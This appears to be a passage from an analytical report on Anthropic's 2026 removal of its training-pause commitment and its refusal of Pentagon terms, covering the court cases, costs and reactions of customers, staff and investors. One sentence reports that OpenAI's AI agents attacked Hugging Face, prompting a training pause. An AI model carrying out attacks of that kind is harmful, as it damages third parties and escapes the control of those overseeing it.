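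California's SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing the pause commitment, because the company had put its legal obligations in a separate document two months earlier. Anthropic was also refusing the Pentagon's terms for using Claude that same week, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of either decision on how people judged the company's principles.

### Delay, form and compensation

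Anthropic dropped the pause commitment despite its safety identity, but that identity may have slowed the change. Karnofsky needed a year to get it through, and he says he wanted it done much faster. Some of that time probably went into designing the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and some into persuading colleagues who were attached to the old promise. Thomas, who supported the change, described feeling something like grief for the original policy. A company whose staff had never believed in the promise could probably have dropped it sooner. The delay did not make Anthropic pause, because its models had not yet reached the levels that would have required it.

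There is better evidence that the identity influenced how Anthropic retreated. Anthropic had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, and it acknowledges that it could have defined them to be easy to meet. It could then have kept the pause commitment on paper without ever having to pause, and few outsiders would have noticed. Anthropic rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It chose the most visible retreat available, although the earlier analysis suggested that a strong identity might push a company towards less visible ones. This may be because many employees would have recognized a quieter retreat and objected to it.

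The timing also helped Anthropic. If it had waited until a dangerous model was ready, critics could have accused it of both breaking its word and endangering the public. By changing the policy first, it became more like the "honest hypocrites" in the experiments, whom people forgave because they had admitted their failings in advance.

The identity may also have led Anthropic to adopt compensating measures, but this is less certain. Risk Reports give outsiders new information, and no law required Anthropic to give its trustees a say over outside reviews. But Karnofsky wanted the Roadmap because he thought it would work better than the old commitments, not to compensate for removing them. The new measures also burden Anthropic far less than a pause would, because they require it to explain a dangerous decision, and in some cases to get approval for it, but not to wait until the danger has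 passed.

OpenAI has a weaker safety identity than Anthropic, yet its written requirements were still in force when it paused some training in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. By then, Anthropic had already given up its general promise to pause.

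## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and how others responded

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic removed its pause commitment, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, although it knew the government was ready to punish it.

### Two limits and a deadline

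American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had still given the company a top secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

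In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance laws had not anticipated what AI could do. It also said that giving up these limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

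The limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in contracts. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use, so keeping its commitment meant refusing to sign a contract without those limits.

Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. The law reserves that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or subvert national security systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

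The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. OpenAI quickly signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

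### Two courts disagree

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Left the designation in force on 8 April |
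| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The two limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei about a possible contract, "I think we are very close here."

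The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side, makes a broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to one that becomes part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". People who hold that view would see Anthropic's firmness as a fault, even if it was sincere.

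After the early rulings, MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic but other agencies could keep using Claude. Military contractors could also use it in work for other customers. The main rulings appear not to have changed this. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and by 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

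If Lin is right about the government's motive, Anthropic's public stance made the consequences of its refusal worse. A company that quietly declined the same contract might have lost only the contract. The government denies this, saying it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public statements.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's executives estimated the damage in sworn statements in March. The first four estimates below come from The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* and the last from TechRound.

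| What Anthropic stood to lose | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
| All expected public-sector business | More than $500 million in annual recurring revenue |
| Future business from a partner that switched to a rival's model | More than $100 million |
| Deals under negotiation with financial institutions | About $180 million |
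| Sales if the government scared companies away more widely | Up to $5 billion |

These figures overlap, and the executives had reason to emphasize the damage because they wanted a court to stop it. Amodei (2026) had the opposite incentive, to reassure customers, when he said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the "vast majority" of them. The estimates also depend on how broadly customers interpreted the ban. Lin's ruling on 26 March blocked the broadest version, so the actual loss was probably far below $5 billion.

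Some private customers hesitated. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, another customer paused a $15 million contract, and more than 100 businesses asked Anthropic about the risks of being associated with it.

Losing all $500 million of its annual public-sector business would cost Anthropic $125 million a quarter, about 0.7% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic was much smaller when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A loss of $5 billion would have roughly equalled everything it had earned from its AI since 2023, although it had just raised $30 billion from investors. In the earlier example, a patient lab would break a clear promise if keeping it cost roughly $1 billion. A year's public-sector sales are below that amount, but the worst-case loss of $5 billion is far above it.

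Some of the damage could last. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Insiders quoted in Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) thought a permanent ban would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years.

Anthropic warned of "material revenue losses" in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also said that the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models in June. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. The Commerce Department may have had reasons unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, but the episode shows how much damage a hostile government could do.

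According to the prospectus, such actions could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, even if Anthropic eventually won in court. Nolan adds that customers might demand extra contractual protections. She also lists possible nationalization among the political risks Anthropic disclosed.

### Customers

Claude had entered the top ten free apps in Apple's American chart after a Super Bowl advertising campaign earlier in the year. It reached first place on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). O'Brien's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* cites the research firm Sensor Tower as reporting that, in the first days of March, Americans downloaded Claude to their phones more often than ChatGPT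 for the first time.

Some of Claude's new users were probably reacting against OpenAI. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, and celebrities helped spread it, according to Bulldog Reporter. The backlash gives some idea of what Anthropic might have faced if it had yielded. Anthropic's own users might have reacted more strongly, because the company would also have been breaking a promise.

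Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off* suggested that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might prove to be "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court quoted that line in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) as evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from refusing. The judges also cited a message in which Amodei told employees that the public and the media "see us as the heroes".

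But downloading Claude is free, and Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which had more reason than consumers to fear the government. Its sales grew quickly later in 2026, but it also released better models in those months, which may explain the growth. The download figures are good evidence that many consumers approved of the refusal, but only weakly suggest that their approval made up for what the refusal cost Anthropic.

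### Staff

Employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. In March a group from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about how AI could be misused.

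These people publicly supported a competitor that was defying a government their own employers wanted to work with. This suggests that yielding would have disappointed many of the researchers Anthropic hopes to recruit. Their support does not show how many would have turned down a job there, or how many of Anthropic's own staff would have left. But the protest that won Google's weapons pledge in 2018 gave Anthropic's managers a reason to take such objections seriously.

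Anthropic's staff now also have a lot to lose if the share price falls. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told NPR that having so many multimillionaires would raise the stakes inside the company. In February employees could not sell shares on a public market, so their support for the refusal may not predict how they would react to a similar dispute now.

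### Investors

Anthropic's chief financial officer warned in March that the government's actions would make raising money more expensive. The company's valuation rose anyway, from $380 billion weeks before the designation, according to Kalkine, to $965 billion in a later funding round, according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*. In November it raised $81.3 billion from its public share sale and another $26 billion in a private placement.

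The government cited the higher valuation in court as a sign that Anthropic had not been harmed. Lin replied that the valuation reflected her March ruling, which had restored the earlier situation. Anthropic's sales were also growing very fast, and investors might have paid more if it had been on good terms with the Pentagon. Still, investors in the share sale were willing to put up a record sum after reading Anthropic's warnings about the dispute.

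In October, before the sale, Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund, and possibly more if it meets certain revenue targets. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, links the pledge to increasingly negative public reactions to AI. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, 5% would be worth $75 billion. As a sunk cost, it would do little to bind Anthropic to its safety promises.

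Public shareholders could make a future refusal harder. Roberto Tallarita, who co-wrote the study of the Business Roundtable's pledge, told NPR that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts profits, "the stock price will react". Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in February, when Amodei was deciding how to answer Hegseth.

### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic's leaders may have refused because they believed in the limits, whatever the effect on the company's reputation. The limits were in the Pentagon's usage policy from the beginning, before any public fight over them. Amodei defended them in private emails from December and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is fairly strong evidence of conviction, though a manager who expected the contract to leak would have had reason to do the same.

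The company's safety identity would also have made yielding more damaging. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with *The New York Times* in February. By the deadline, newspapers had covered the dispute for weeks, so he could not have given in quietly. In the negotiations, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept the two that Amodei had discussed in public. One would expect this from a company protecting its reputation, but a company acting purely on conviction might have done the same, because those two restrictions also covered some of the most harmful uses.

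Some critics think Anthropic refused the terms for publicity. *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, a Washington Examiner article whose writer had organized a letter urging Hegseth to cancel the contract, called the result a "branding coup". The Pentagon also accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. The refusal did bring good publicity, but that does not show that publicity was the motive. Anthropic could not have known that Claude would top the app charts, and it kept exchanging draft contracts with the Pentagon until 4 March, after it had received most of the attention. A company that mainly wanted a public fight would have had little reason to keep trying to settle it.

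Yielding might also have gained Anthropic less than Hegseth's offer implied. The company already had enemies in the administration. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had accused it of "fear-mongering" the previous October, and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the dispute was "as much of a political fight as a military use issue". The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin read this as conceding that accepting the terms would not have protected the company. If Amodei expected the hostility to continue, he had less reason to give up the limits.

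Conviction and reputation probably both mattered, but the evidence does not clearly show how much each did. Amodei had publicly tied the company's name to limits he seems to have believed in anyway.

### Two decisions in one week

Anthropic published the policy without its pause commitment two days before it publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Customers or employees upset by the first decision soon had a prominent reason to think well of the company again.

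Anthropic's rapid growth after February is therefore weaker evidence that it could drop the pause commitment with little harm to itself. The retreat may have driven away some customers and recruits while the refusal attracted others, leaving no visible loss. The retreat could also have hidden some of the refusal's benefit, if it put off people who would otherwise have admired the refusal.

Anthropic probably did not plan the overlap. Holden Karnofsky had been working on the new policy for a year, and Hegseth set his deadline on the day it came out. But the dispute had been in the news since January, so the company may have realized that the coverage would draw attention away from the policy.

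### Why this line held when the pause commitment did not

| | Pause commitment | Limits on military use |
|---|---|---|
| How clear a breach would be | It depended on test results that had become ambiguous | Anthropic would have signed a contract without the limits |
| Who was paying attention | Mainly people who follow AI safety | A national audience, including the president |
| Who was demanding a retreat | No single person or organization | Hegseth, with a deadline |
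| Possible cost of holding firm | Up to $5.4 billion for three months at late-2026 sales, and far more for a longer pause | Up to $5 billion in 2026, but probably much less |
| Effect on competition | Rivals could overtake Anthropic's models | Anthropic could keep developing and selling its models |

The worst-case costs of refusing the Pentagon and of pausing are surprisingly similar, so the amount of money at stake does not by itself explain why Anthropic treated them differently. Anthropic could ask a court to reduce its losses from refusing the Pentagon, and a judge did so within a month, but it could not ask a court to make competitors wait during a pause. Losing the Pentagon as a customer also did not slow Anthropic's research, whereas it could have lost its place among the leading labs during a long pause.

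Having an identifiable opponent also made it harder for Anthropic to back down. It could cite ambiguous tests when it dropped the pause commitment, but Hegseth had offered no evidence that Claude had become reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If Anthropic had given in to him, it would have had no new information to justify the change, and anyone could have seen that it had yielded to a threat.

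Anthropic had argued against pausing alone because less careful developers would continue, and it could have used the same argument to justify accepting the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had other suppliers, and OpenAI soon signed a deal, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the military. Anthropic refused anyway, which suggests that it gave more weight to its own responsibility, or its reputation, when its survival as a leading lab was not at stake.

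On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI systems were safe and would stay under human control, and said it would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise resembles the abandoned pause commitment more than the limits on military use, because it sets no test for when Anthropic has broken it and keeping it could mean falling behind competitors. Anthropic's refusal in February is therefore only modest evidence that it would keep this promise in a close race.
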